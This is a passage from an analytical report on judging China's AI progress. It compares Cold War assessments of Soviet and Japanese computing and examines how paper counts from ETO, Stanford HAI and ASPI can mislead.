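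Their starting point was a survey of 29 Chinese institutions, *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022). It lists ten working on mainstream computational AI, ten on brain-inspired AI, and ten on brain-computer interfaces or chips modelled on the brain, with the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation appearing twice. The survey is good evidence that the other routes exist and have state support. It cannot show how China divides its effort, because the authors chose ten examples of each. They wrote that approaches needing large amounts of data and computing power received most of the resources and attention.

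The 2025 report draws on scientists' statements and a review of 63 papers. Zhu Songchun, who directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compared China's success with language models to climbing Everest when the real goal is the moon. The papers are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Many came from searches for general AI together with language models, which were likely to turn up discussion of the models' limits, and several of the 24 papers highlighted in the report are about improving language models. The report also documents Western scientists making the same criticisms, so the Chinese scientists' statements are weak evidence of a separate national route.

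The paper's own argument that language models had no real means of reasoning has held up poorly, since such models have since found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. This does not settle what China is doing, because a government can fund an approach that fails, as Japan did with its Fifth Generation computers in the 1980s.

Robots are the best evidence for Hannas's view. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) traces how embodied AI entered the premier's annual work report in March 2025 and the Central Committee's priorities that October. The city of Beijing plans to have about 10,000 embodied-AI robots in use and an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) by 2027. The top level of one Chinese standard for grading embodied systems is artificial general intelligence (AGI), another name for general AI.

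All this shows strong state support for robots, but a government worried about a shrinking workforce would want robots whether or not they led to general AI. *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, treats the subject mainly as industrial policy and notes that Chinese humanoid robots still depend on Nvidia's chips and software. Embodiment and language models also may not be separate routes to general AI. Pu Muming, a leading Chinese neuroscientist whom Hannas and colleagues quote in support of embodiment, expects a language model to serve as the robot's brain.

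Other analysts think that Chinese leaders care more about using AI throughout the economy than about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The government's 2026 work report supports this view. It calls for expanding the "AI+" programme for spreading AI through industry and for promoting large-scale commercial use (CGTN, 2026). In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab notes that the executive summary of the March 2026 Five-Year Plan does not mention AGI. She quotes senior figures who think getting AI to everyone matters more than chasing AGI.

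Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues the opposite, that the Party treats AGI as a top priority. The body of the Five-Year Plan partly supports him, because it tells researchers to "explore pathways" towards general AI. The Chinese term is ambiguous. According to a translator's note from CSET, Chinese writers usually use it to mean broadly capable AI rather than a humanlike mind. But the plan mentions general-purpose large models separately, which Qian takes as a sign that the term now means something more ambitious.

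Even so, "explore" is a weak verb for a top priority. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought China's leaders seemed surprised by their own developers' success with DeepSeek-R1, which would be strange if they had been directing a race to AGI. Qian's judgement that Beijing is curious about AGI but not committed to it fits the evidence better than Johnson's.

A third view is that the leading Chinese developers are on much the same path as the American ones, whatever their government or the state institutes want. American companies expect AI that writes code and does research to help them build better AI faster. In February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax said AI was generating 80 per cent of its newly committed code, and Z.ai and Moonshot have also invested heavily in coding agents. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that fed records of agents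 using tools back into training, and said the system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days.

Neither MiniMax nor the institute called this recursive self-improvement, the usual American term. Qian warns that analysts who search Chinese documents for American vocabulary will miss such work. Mirror-imaging can therefore hide similarities between the two countries' work as well as differences.

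These are the developers' own claims, but their released models are firmer evidence, as captured equipment was in Korea. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are both large language models. The match is incomplete, because Qian finds that ByteDance and Tencent have put more into world models, which predict how surroundings respond to an action. She also suggests that a shortage of chips gives Chinese researchers a reason to prefer theories of intelligence in which computing power matters less. American companies, which have more chips, have a corresponding reason to believe computing power is decisive.

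The three views are largely about different groups. Hannas writes mostly about state institutes, the applications-first view is about political leaders, and the same-path view is about companies. On present evidence, all three are probably partly right. The same-path view is well supported for the best-known model developers, and the applications-first view fits most central policy. Hannas has shown that the other routes exist, but not that they are large or likely to succeed. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), he and his colleagues again acknowledged that large models take up a significant part of China's AI investment.

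A government can endorse robots, applications and AGI in the same paragraph of a plan or speech without choosing among them. Its allocation of chips and senior researchers is better evidence of which view matters most, because both are scarce and giving them to one project means taking them from another.

| View | Where scarce chips and researchers would go | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
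| China is taking other routes to general AI | Large training runs at state institutes, on systems not built around a language model | The institutes' robots and agents run mainly on ordinary language models |
| Leaders put applications first | Running existing models in factories, hospitals and government offices | The state reserves the best chips for training frontier models while deployment waits |
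| Leading developers follow the American path | Larger language models and coding agents at the main companies | Those companies move most of their training to another kind of system |

A chip shortage would be the most informative moment, because officials would have to choose between a company's next big training run, a ministry's need to run existing models, and an institute's experiments with robots. Outsiders would need to know how the chips were divided, but they do not currently know even how the money is divided. According to the Washington Times (2025), Hannas said that nobody has exact spending figures for Chinese research. Performance would be easier to observe. If a brain-inspired or embodied system matched the best language models on general tests with far less computing power, that approach would matter even if its budget had been small.

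## Earlier attempts to follow foreign computing and AI

In the 1960s some American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon run its economy through a national computer network. In the 1980s others feared that Japan would build intelligent machines first. Both fears began with published plans, and neither came true. In the same years, American readers made many sound judgements about foreign computing, mostly on narrower questions.

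### The cybernetics scare

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener described cybernetics in 1948 as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Soviet scientists used the word far more broadly. After Stalin's death, researchers revived fields he had suppressed, such as genetics, under names like "biological cybernetics". Economists proposed linking regional computer centres into a network that would plan and manage the whole economy. In 1961 the Communist Party's new programme gave cybernetics a crucial part in building communism.

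Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) describes the American reaction to Soviet cybernetics. The CIA set up a special branch to study it. In October 1962 the branch's head, John Ford, was briefing Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials when news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, read Ford's summary and warned that by 1970 self-teaching computers might be managing whole Soviet industries. He wrote that "we are finished" if the United States kept neglecting cybernetics.

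The president asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to set up a panel. Its members included Willis Ware of RAND, who had visited the Soviet Union with a delegation of computer scientists in 1959, and John Pierce, who later led ALPAC. Another member, the economist Kenneth Arrow, thought Soviet mathematical planning did no more than American corporations were already doing. Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 and could find only one modern automated factory, a champagne bottling plant.

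The CIA remained alarmed. In 1964 its analysts reported that architects were designing the network's Moscow centre for a chosen site, and a year later they expected regional links between computer centres by 1967. But the institute responsible for the idea only got its first computer in 1967, and had to install it in a local high school. Its first network linked that machine to another in Leningrad. Officials throughout the Soviet bureaucracy had resisted a reform that threatened their power, and the defence ministry, which was building its own network, refused to share it.

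The analysts had mistaken the hopes of Soviet enthusiasts for government policy. They also counted renamed institutions as new. The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) reported that six new institutes had roughly doubled the total, although it described the ones in Yerevan and Baku as reorganised computer centres. It was more careful about the network, which it described as still at an early stage of research and development.

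### Good theory and too few machines

The CIA assessed Soviet AI separately, mainly from open literature, in *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR* (1964). Its analysts judged Soviet research to be about as advanced as American research and likely to progress at least as fast. They thought that significant theoretical results were highly probable within five years and that Soviet engineers would probably be able to build the equipment.

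Their evidence about theory was good. At the Institute of Automation and Telemechanics in Moscow, Mark Ayzerman was teaching a machine to recognise handwritten digits. He treated each digit as a point in a space with one dimension per measured feature, so that different versions of the same digit would lie close together. In one of his methods, each training example added a "potential" that was strongest at its own point and weakened with distance. The machine gave a new digit the label whose examples produced the highest potential at that digit's point. After seeing ten examples of each of five digits, it correctly identified 150 new examples of each. With all ten digits, its accuracy fell to 85 per cent.

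The forecast about theory came true. In 1968 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who worked at the same institute, published early results from a mathematical theory of when a machine trained on examples will also be right about new ones. Their theory is now part of the foundations of machine learning, and in the 1990s researchers combined it with Ayzerman's idea of potentials.

The forecast about equipment was much less accurate. According to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971), Soviet factories made about 800 computers in 1970, and American factories about 16,000. Soviet engineers designed the logic of their machines well, but the tape drives and printers were poor. Workers did so much of the work by hand that two machines of the same model sometimes could not run the same programs. Sinkov had found a similar divide between Soviet science and technology in the 1950s,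 and the 1964 analysts would have done better to forecast the two separately.

They did recognise that AI researchers had no agreed standard for comparing countries. An American expert would rate Soviet work poorly if nobody there followed his own approach, while a rival who thought that approach was a dead end would praise Soviet scientists for avoiding it.

Ware's 1959 visit led to a small group at RAND that translated Soviet writing on computers. *What Did the Americans Know?* (2011), a study from the Computer History Museum, explains that the group chose to use only open material, partly to show the CIA that it could match the results of espionage. From 1967 the group published a news bulletin, which became *Soviet Cybernetics Review* in 1969. The group realised that some Soviet claims were deliberate misinformation, so it had to compare sources. In *Soviet Cybernetics Technology*, Ware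 and Holland (1963) had already noted that an article on the BESM-II computer contradicted other accounts.

Some of the review's best evidence came from Soviet admissions of failure. Holland (1972), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 2, No. 4*, reported a Soviet admission that a line of computers formerly called third-generation (built with integrated circuits) was in fact second-generation. Holland (1973), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 3, No. 1*, noted that a television factory in Lvov needed more accounting staff with its much-praised computer system than it had before. Soviet officials, who had good reason to exaggerate success, had little reason to invent failures like these.

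The most important decision was to build a family of computers closely modelled on IBM's System/360. A senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences told the group of these plans about 1964, but the official history dated the decision to December 1969 (Holland, 1974, *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*). RAND closed *Soviet Cybernetics Review* in 1974, partly because the Soviet bloc was producing less computing work of its own.

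The Joint Publications Research Service ran a separate series on foreign machine translation and information processing. By 1966 the series had reached 173 issues, and ALPAC thought it valuable to researchers. Reports from the service made up 118 of the 250 entries in one government bibliography on machine translation. Researchers could therefore use the series whether or not the foreign work was ahead.

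By the mid-1970s the CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc was about seven years behind the West in general-purpose computers, and expected its policy of copying IBM to lengthen the lag. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated separate lags for seven technologies, from at least three years for internal memory to more than ten for fast magnetic storage. It forecast that the American lead would grow slightly during the rest of the decade, and the Soviet industry never caught up.

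They measured each lag from the first delivery of equivalent civilian products in the two countries, and said that counting quality and volume would add at least several more years. For example, they put Soviet microprocessors four to six years behind but suspected that output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller than in the non-Communist world. Good work on a few machines had misled people before. In 1955 the New York Times reported on its front page that a Soviet "electronic brain" equalled the best American ones, but by the end of 1970 there were only 32 copies of the BESM-6, the most powerful Soviet computer of the late 1960s.

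These later estimates drew on direct observation as well as reading. Western visitors had seen Soviet computer factories, and American experts had examined the machines. Analysts in 1971 also had a list of more than 1,200 installations, about a fifth of all the computers the Soviet Union had built. Only 2 per cent of those listed belonged to military organisations, but the analysts thought secrecy had made this figure too low.

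### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. Work began the following April at the new Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), under Kazuhiro Fuchi. Engineers defined the first four generations of computers by their components, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips. The fifth was meant to reason from stored knowledge and talk with people in ordinary language. Researchers would write the knowledge as logical statements, and a machine with many processors would draw conclusions from them in parallel.

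| Goal published in 1981 | Position in 1992 |
|---|---|
| A machine that makes 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second | Prototypes with up to 512 processors and peak speeds above 100 million |
| Translation with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90 per cent accuracy | No such system from ICOT; a separate project was compiling electronic dictionaries |
| Computers that people could consult in everyday language | Experimental programs, but no commercial product |

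Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck did the most to alarm American readers. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), they urged the United States to respond with a national effort of its own. They doubted that Japan would meet all its goals in ten years but argued that even partial success could let Japanese companies dominate the computer industry.

John McCarthy, who coined the term artificial intelligence, suggested a different motive in a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). He saw the project as one attempt by Japan to stop relying on imported science and produce more of its own. That reading made the project seem less threatening, though a country can want both scientific independence and a larger market share.

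Other governments and companies responded quickly. *Project START* describes three programmes as answers to "Japan's challenge": MCC (a research consortium of American companies), Alvey in Britain and ESPRIT in the European Community. The American government's largest programme was the Strategic Computing Initiative of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which cost more than $1 billion between 1983 and 1993.

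Accounts differ on how much Japan influenced the American programme. A summary published by the Swiss university EPFL calls the Japanese project the inspiration and compares the American reaction with the one to Sputnik. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, traces the programme to the armed forces' need for faster computers. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the original plan, also begins with critical problems in defence. This is weak evidence, because a defence agency would have stressed military needs even if Japan had been its main concern. But DARPA had paid for AI research since the early 1960s and hardly needed Japan for the idea. The Japanese project probably made the money easier to obtain.

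The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, after the ministry had spent about $400 million on it. ICOT had built its parallel machines and a programming language for them, and it gave the software away. Few companies wanted the machines, because ordinary processors were improving every year and cost much less. According to a summary by Watkins, executives told the New York Times that the project had at least trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science.

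### Why a plan is not a forecast

A published plan is good evidence of what officials want, or at least of what they want others to think they want. Planners also have a reason to set ambitious targets, which help them win a budget. To forecast from a plan, an analyst has to estimate whether the money will last, the method will work and anyone will still want the result.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck went wrong on the last of these. They had allowed for technical failure and still overestimated the project, because ICOT's partial success brought Japan little commercial advantage. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative was meant to develop machine intelligence within ten years and did not, so a Japanese analyst who took its plan as a forecast would also have been misled.

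*Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), by the CIA's Office of Economic Research, had used a better method of assessing Soviet plans. Ryad was the Soviet name for copies of IBM's System/360. The Soviet government had announced no production target, so the CIA's economists inferred one from officials' remarks and a plan to train 160,000 computer specialists. They concluded that Moscow probably hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 Ryad computers a year by 1975.

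The economists then looked at what the plan required. When the programme began, Soviet factories were not mass-producing integrated circuits or the circuit boards for them, and work on magnetic discs was at an early stage. By 1973 the programme was at least three years late. Soviet planners had also decided to raise output of an obsolete model, the Minsk-32, to 900 a year, an expensive step for a government expecting plenty of new computers. The economists forecast that factories would probably produce only a few hundred Ryad machines in 1975, perhaps a tenth of the apparent target.

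### Panels of working scientists

From the 1980s, the Japanese Technology Evaluation Center (JTEC), funded mainly by the National Science Foundation, helped American agencies judge foreign research. It assembled small panels of American scientists and engineers who worked in the field they were assessing. Panel members read the Japanese literature, spent about a week visiting laboratories, and let their hosts correct factual errors before publication.

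The panels compared Japan with the United States in basic research, advanced development and finished products. For each, they rated whether Japan was ahead, level or behind, and used an arrow to show whether it was gaining or losing ground. This format would have suited Soviet AI in 1964, when theory was strong and manufacturing was weak. Unlike a phrase such as "two years behind", it also separated a country's present position from its direction.

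Feigenbaum led the panel on knowledge-based systems, programs that reason from stored facts and rules. It visited Japan in 1992 and reported the next year. The panel respected ICOT's work on parallel computing but found that it had done little to change how Japanese companies used AI. By then Feigenbaum had ten years of results to examine as well as access to the laboratories, so comparing the panel's report with his 1983 book is not a fair test of the panel method.

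Panels have weaknesses of their own. Hosts choose what to show visitors, and companies protect their most valuable work. Experts can also share a mistaken assumption, as the outside panels on the Alfa submarine did. And many members depend on research funding that may grow if the foreign country seems to be ahead.

There is little evidence that JTEC's ratings were accurate. In 2004 R. D. Shelton and Geoffrey Holdridge, who ran the centre's successor, compared panel ratings of American and European research with indicators such as counts of papers. This comparison can show whether the two methods broadly agree, but both could be wrong about which country will lead. The arrows are particularly hard to score because they came without dates or probabilities. The simplest test would be to have a new panel rate the same field five years later, without seeing the old ratings, and check how often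 the arrows had pointed the right way.

### Whether foreign threats are inflated

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who worked with Wiesner's cybernetics panel, recalled that American AI research would have had all the money it could use for years if the panel had called the Soviet programme dangerous. Instead, the panel reported that the CIA's document was "a fairy story". This is Simon's own flattering account, and the field lost little by the panel's honesty, since ARPA (now DARPA) funded AI lavishly from 1963 anyway.

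Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American technology companies have given in to the same temptation. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024 a website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed a California bill on safety testing, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

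Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter limits on chip exports so that China does not build powerful AI first. Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each company's position suits its business, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell them chips. Both could be sincere, but officials cannot choose between these policies based only on the claim that America is in a race.

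A company can profit from a true statement, so this evidence doesn't show that the warnings are false. It also doesn't show that they changed policy. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while military contractors were warning about China. But AI was also improving quickly, so the request might have grown without the warnings. Transformer has interests too. It discloses that its main funder also supported two of the research groups it credits with shaping the Biden administration's policy on China, and its article draws on a paper that the article's author and editor helped write.

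People who defend the warnings reply that underestimating a rival can do more harm than overestimating it, because a government can replace wasted money but may not be able to recover lost time. The early estimates put the first Soviet bomb years later than it came, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised investors who could have read about it beforehand.

That is a good reason to prepare for unlikely threats, but it does not justify exaggerating their probability. Suppose preparing costs 10 units and fully prevents a loss of 100. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the threat is more than 10 per cent likely, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 15 per cent can say so and still support it. If the analyst says 60 per cent to be safe, the government could reasonably pay up to 60 units for protection worth 15. Overestimates can also make a rival feel threatened and build more, a risk American officials should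 have learned to consider from the missile gap.

The reaction to R1 shows how easily people can use a real surprise to support a decision already made. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released the model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 proved that Trump had been right. The model was good evidence that Chinese developers were closer than many Americans had thought, but it was little evidence of whether Biden's order had held American companies back.

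Governments have to rely on experts who have a stake in the answer, because most people who understand foreign AI well also work on AI or compete with those who do. But governments can ask what each expert stands to gain and give extra weight to statements that go against the expert's interest. A chip company that says export controls are working, or an AI developer that says its Chinese rivals are further behind than officials believe, deserves more attention than a company that asks for money along with its warning.

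## Counting and mapping AI papers

A government that distrusts experts with a stake in the answer can count published research instead. Bibliometrics measures research by counting papers, authors and citations, and anyone who applies the same rules to the same records can get the same results. People can still choose the count that suits them, because China leads the United States in AI research by some counts and trails by others.

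### How a tracking system works

CSET runs one of the main public systems, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). It holds records of more than 280 million scholarly articles from five sources. The sources include OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and a large preprint server, where researchers post papers before or instead of sending them to a journal.

The same paper can appear as a preprint, a conference paper and an entry in several catalogues, so ETO's software first removes duplicates. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the software treats two records as one paper if they match on at least two of four items (title, abstract, reference list and digital identifier). One match is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also agree. Without this step, duplicates would probably inflate the counts for AI more than for most subjects, because AI researchers post so many preprints.

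The software then has to identify which papers concern AI. ETO trained a language model on preprints whose authors had labelled them by subject, and used it to classify every other paper since 2010 with an English title or abstract. Narrower subjects are harder to classify. When two people separately judged whether each of 256 papers concerned AI safety, they agreed on 75 per cent of them. ETO's software for that subject finds about 80 per cent of the safety papers, and 73 per cent of the papers it selects are about safety. For every 100 real safety papers, it would miss 20 and wrongly include 29, so its total of about 109 would be close to correct despite these errors.

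ETO assigns papers to countries by the authors' institutions. A paper with two American authors and one Chinese author counts once for each country.

To map research, ETO sorts the papers into nearly 92,000 clusters. It links papers that cite each other or have similar titles and abstracts, and an algorithm looks for groups with many links inside and few to the outside. Because the algorithm is partly random, ETO runs it five times and ignores any citation link between papers that land in the same cluster fewer than three times. ETO then rates each cluster's growth over the past three years against that of all the others.

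ETO adds new papers roughly monthly but last redrew the clusters in 2025. A subject that appeared in 2026 therefore has no cluster yet, and its papers are scattered among older clusters. Bagnall's digest of Soviet journals had a similar weakness, because its screeners looked for subjects already on their list.

### Forecasting which fields will grow

Intelligence agencies also want to know which fields will grow next. From 2011 to 2017, IARPA ran the FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition) programme to develop software that would identify emerging technologies from papers and patents in English and Chinese. The programme was based on the hypothesis that such technologies leave "discernible traces" in public literature, according to IARPA's *FUSE* page.

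The researchers struggled to decide how to judge success. They tried comparing the software's rankings with experts' opinions and checking how often scientists later used the terms it chose. A few extra papers could make a tiny field seem to be growing very fast, and information from later years leaked into the software's training data.

They eventually borrowed a standard from storm forecasting, described in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020). (One of the three had been FUSE's founding manager.) Forecasters who warn of a major storm three days ahead are right about one time in three, and they miss about half of all major storms. For each correct warning there are two false alarms and one missed storm, so the score is one in four, or 25 per cent. Correctly predicted quiet days do not count, because they would give almost any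 forecaster a high score.

Klavans and his co-authors applied this test to about 100,000 research communities, each a cluster of papers on one problem. They counted a community's growth as exceptional if its share of all papers rose by at least 8 per cent a year from its previous peak. Measuring from the peak avoids mistaking recovery from a slump for new growth. One community grew by 14.8 per cent a year over three years, but by only 6.3 per cent a year from its peak. The method beat the 25 per cent standard in six of nine broad fields and in 10 of 11 computing disciplines. However, the tests used past years, and some later citations had helped to define the communities.

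ETO did worse with a similar method in practice. According to ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, only about 10 per cent of the clusters that its first model flagged grew that fast. The storm score can never exceed the share of warnings that are correct, so the model scored at most about 10 per cent. In the historical data that ETO used to build a replacement, slightly under 9 per cent of clusters had extreme growth, so picking clusters at random might have worked almost as well. The replacement is a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster. ETO reports large gains on historical data, but nobody can score the network's forecasts for 2026 to 2028 until those years are over.

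### How the leader changes with the measure

The most widely quoted national figures come from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that Chinese institutions had more than twice the American share of AI papers from 2024. ETO counts 459,932 papers from 2019 to 2024 with a Chinese author and 261,681 with an American one.

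| Measure | China | United States | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers, 2024 (Stanford HAI) | 17.8% | 7.3% | China |
| Most-cited tenth of AI papers, 2019–2024 (ETO) | 33% | 24% | China |
| The 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 (Stanford HAI) | 41 | 46 | United States |
| Notable AI models, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 30 | 50 | United States |

China leads in the most-cited tenth of AI papers mainly because it publishes so much. By ETO's figures, about 16 per cent of American AI papers reach that group, compared with 13 per cent of Chinese ones. But the American lead in the top 100 is shrinking fast. In 2021 the United States had 64 of these papers and China had 33. Another change as large as the one between 2023 and 2024 would put China ahead.

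The list of notable models reflects more than capability. Epoch AI, a research institute, selects the models by hand, and one reason it includes a model is a high citation rate. The totals also change as Epoch adds models. Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter lists 59 American models and 35 Chinese, although the ratio is almost the same.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, counts the most-cited tenth of papers in 74 technologies. In its 2026 update, which covers 2021 to 2025, ASPI puts China first in 69 of them. One is natural language processing, the field that produced language models, where the United States previously led narrowly. ASPI also rates the risk of a Chinese monopoly as high in 41 technologies, including machine learning, though "monopoly" is a strong word for a lead in published papers, which rivals can read too. ASPI gives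 that rating when a country publishes more than three times as many highly cited papers as its nearest rival and has at least eight of the top ten institutions.

### What distorts the counts

Stanford HAI could not assign 39 per cent of the 2024 papers to any country because of missing addresses. To draw level with China, the United States would need a share of these unassigned papers about 27 percentage points larger than China's. That is unlikely, so China's lead in volume is probably real. The trend is less certain, because the American share fell by three percentage points in 2024, the same year that the unassigned share jumped. Stanford HAI thinks changes in the records probably caused the jump.

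All these systems also undercount work in Chinese. ETO and many other foreign organisations have lost access to journals published in China, and ETO's AI classifier works only on papers with an English title or abstract. China's lead in total output is therefore probably larger than the table shows. The gap matters most for subjects that Chinese authors seldom write about in English. CSET had to use Chinese-language papers for a 2021 study of AI research by China's police and armed forces.

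Researchers tend to cite work from their own country, which raises the citation counts of countries with many researchers. The economists Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay found that this bias was larger in China than in any other major country. After they adjusted for it, China ranked fourth in citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. Their figures cover science in general, so the correction for AI could be larger or smaller.

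Patent citation counts may be biased in favour of the United States. China received 74 per cent of the AI patents granted in 2024, but later patents cite American AI patents far more often than Chinese ones. American law requires applicants to disclose earlier work they know to be relevant, so American patents tend to cite more work, much of it American.

Paying researchers for papers can raise output without raising capability. Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu found that Chinese universities paid an average of about $44,000 for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* in 2016. In 2020 the government told universities to stop paying bonuses per paper. Changes like this can shift national paper counts even if laboratories do the same research as before. However, careers in China still depend on publication, as they do in most countries.

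Some papers are fraudulent. In 2023 the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 9,600 articles, many of them produced by companies that sell fake papers. About 8,200 of the retracted articles had a Chinese co-author, and some appeared in a journal on computational intelligence. Even if all 8,200 had been AI papers, they would make up less than 2 per cent of ETO's Chinese total, so these retractions cannot explain China's lead. Undetected fakes are harder to account for, and they can inflate the citation counts of the papers they cite.

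Papers by international teams or by authors with several employers can be credited to more than one country. The ten countries with the most papers in Stanford HAI's top 100 for 2024 have 155 credits between them. Some authors may also list a university that they barely work for. In 2023 Spanish newspapers reported that Saudi universities were paying highly cited foreign scientists to name them as an employer. Saudi Arabia is in ETO's top ten countries for highly cited AI papers but not in its top ten for AI papers overall. Either such payments or good research could explain the difference.

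The counts are also out of date. ETO's *Research Almanac*, updated in August 2026, covers papers only up to 2024, because ETO considers roughly the latest two years of its data incomplete. An official who consults it today sees Chinese research as it was before DeepSeek released R1. Journals cause part of this delay. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined academic evaluations of AI and found a median time of about 180 days from submission to publication.

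For anyone interested in the best models, the largest gap in the published papers is company research. Industry produced 92 per cent of the notable models in 2025, but companies wrote only six of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, down from 19 for 2022. A company can also publish a paper but withhold the important details, as OpenAI did in its report on GPT-4.

Company databases can't fully fill this gap, because they often don't label AI companies as such. Arnold, Boisson and colleagues (2021), in *Using Machine Learning to Fill Gaps in Chinese AI Market Data*, used software to search 235,000 Chinese web documents for companies involved in AI, then looked up 888 of these companies in two leading commercial databases, Crunchbase and PEData. At least one database included 97 per cent of them, but only 21 per cent had a label or description that mentioned AI.

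The researchers checked 40 of the 704 unlabelled companies the software had picked out and found that 28 had meaningful AI work and 12 did not. If that rate held for the rest, and all the labelled companies were genuine, the databases had labelled about 27 per cent of the real AI companies. Many of the missing ones were not serious developers, however. One made televisions with voice control, and someone counting AI start-ups might reasonably leave it out. But the databases could also miss an important developer inside a company known for something else. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund.

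### Whether papers predict capability

ASPI treats highly cited papers as a sign of a country's future technological strength, not its present level. ETO is more cautious and tells users not to use the Almanac to decide which country is ahead overall.

Nobody seems to have tested properly whether papers predict AI capability. The FUSE researchers and ETO tested whether papers predict later papers, not capability. A proper test would use the papers published up to a certain year to forecast who would have the best models several years later, then check whether this forecast was better than a simpler one based on money and chips.

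In a rough comparison, China and the United States are the top two countries for both AI papers and notable models, but in opposite order. Paper counts are a poor guide to the countries below them. India published almost four times as many AI papers as South Korea between 2019 and 2024, but South Korea produced five notable models in 2025, the third most in the world, while India does not appear in Stanford HAI's chart.

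For individual organisations, the match is worse still:

| Organisation | AI papers, 2019–2024 (ETO) | Notable models, 2025 (Stanford HAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 25,877 | Not in the top 20 |
| Tsinghua University | 14,290 | 4 |
| Microsoft | 4,641 | Not in the top 20 |
| Alibaba | 3,663 | 11 |
| State Grid Corporation of China | 1,834 | Not in the top 20 |
| OpenAI | Outside the ten most prolific companies | 19 |
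| Anthropic | Outside the ten most prolific companies | 7 |
| DeepSeek | Outside the ten most prolific companies | 4 |
| Moonshot AI | Outside the ten most prolific companies | 3 |

An analyst who ranked Chinese institutions by the number of AI papers they published would have put DeepSeek and Moonshot near the bottom. DeepSeek had published only about 15 papers before it released V3 in December 2024, and Moonshot had published about ten before Kimi K2. The Chinese Academy of Sciences averaged about 12 a day over six years. State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network, published more AI papers than Meta or Nvidia.

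Citation counts would not have helped much. DeepSeek released V2 in 2024 but was not among the 15 organisations with the most papers in Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited AI papers for that year. New papers need time to collect citations, so a new company is likely to appear late in a list of highly cited work.

The comparison somewhat understates the value of paper counts. DeepSeek was trying to build the best language model, while the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has many institutes, was not. National totals may also measure the supply of trained researchers, which companies need. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers behind DeepSeek's main papers and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China. China's universities probably did contribute to DeepSeek's success, but nobody could have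 predicted from their output which company would succeed, or when.

Good research may also fail to become a good product. In the *Nature* news story *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, reposted on e-mc2.gr, a researcher gives aircraft engines as an example. China ranks first in ASPI's count of research on advanced engines, but its C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from a Franco-American company.

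Reading DeepSeek's few papers was far more informative than counting them. They described the training method behind R1 and a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips. A mapping system would be most useful if it could find papers like these soon after they appear. Researchers published more than 130,000 English-language papers on large language models between 2019 and 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, so nobody can read them all. Software could search the text for signs of large training runs or unusual equipment and pick out a few hundred papers for specialists to read, without waiting for citations.

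## Reading Chinese-language documents on AI

Research papers describe work already done, while most other Chinese documents on AI describe what somebody wants, such as a ministry's goal or an army office's search for a supplier. Analysts need these other documents because papers seldom cover military needs or company finances, but readers can easily mistake the wishes in them for achievements.

### Intentions, purchases and working systems

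| Document | Good evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Government plan | Goals officials will state in public | Whether money and chips follow |
| Leader's speech | Priorities, and wording that lower officials will repeat | Which priority wins when two conflict |
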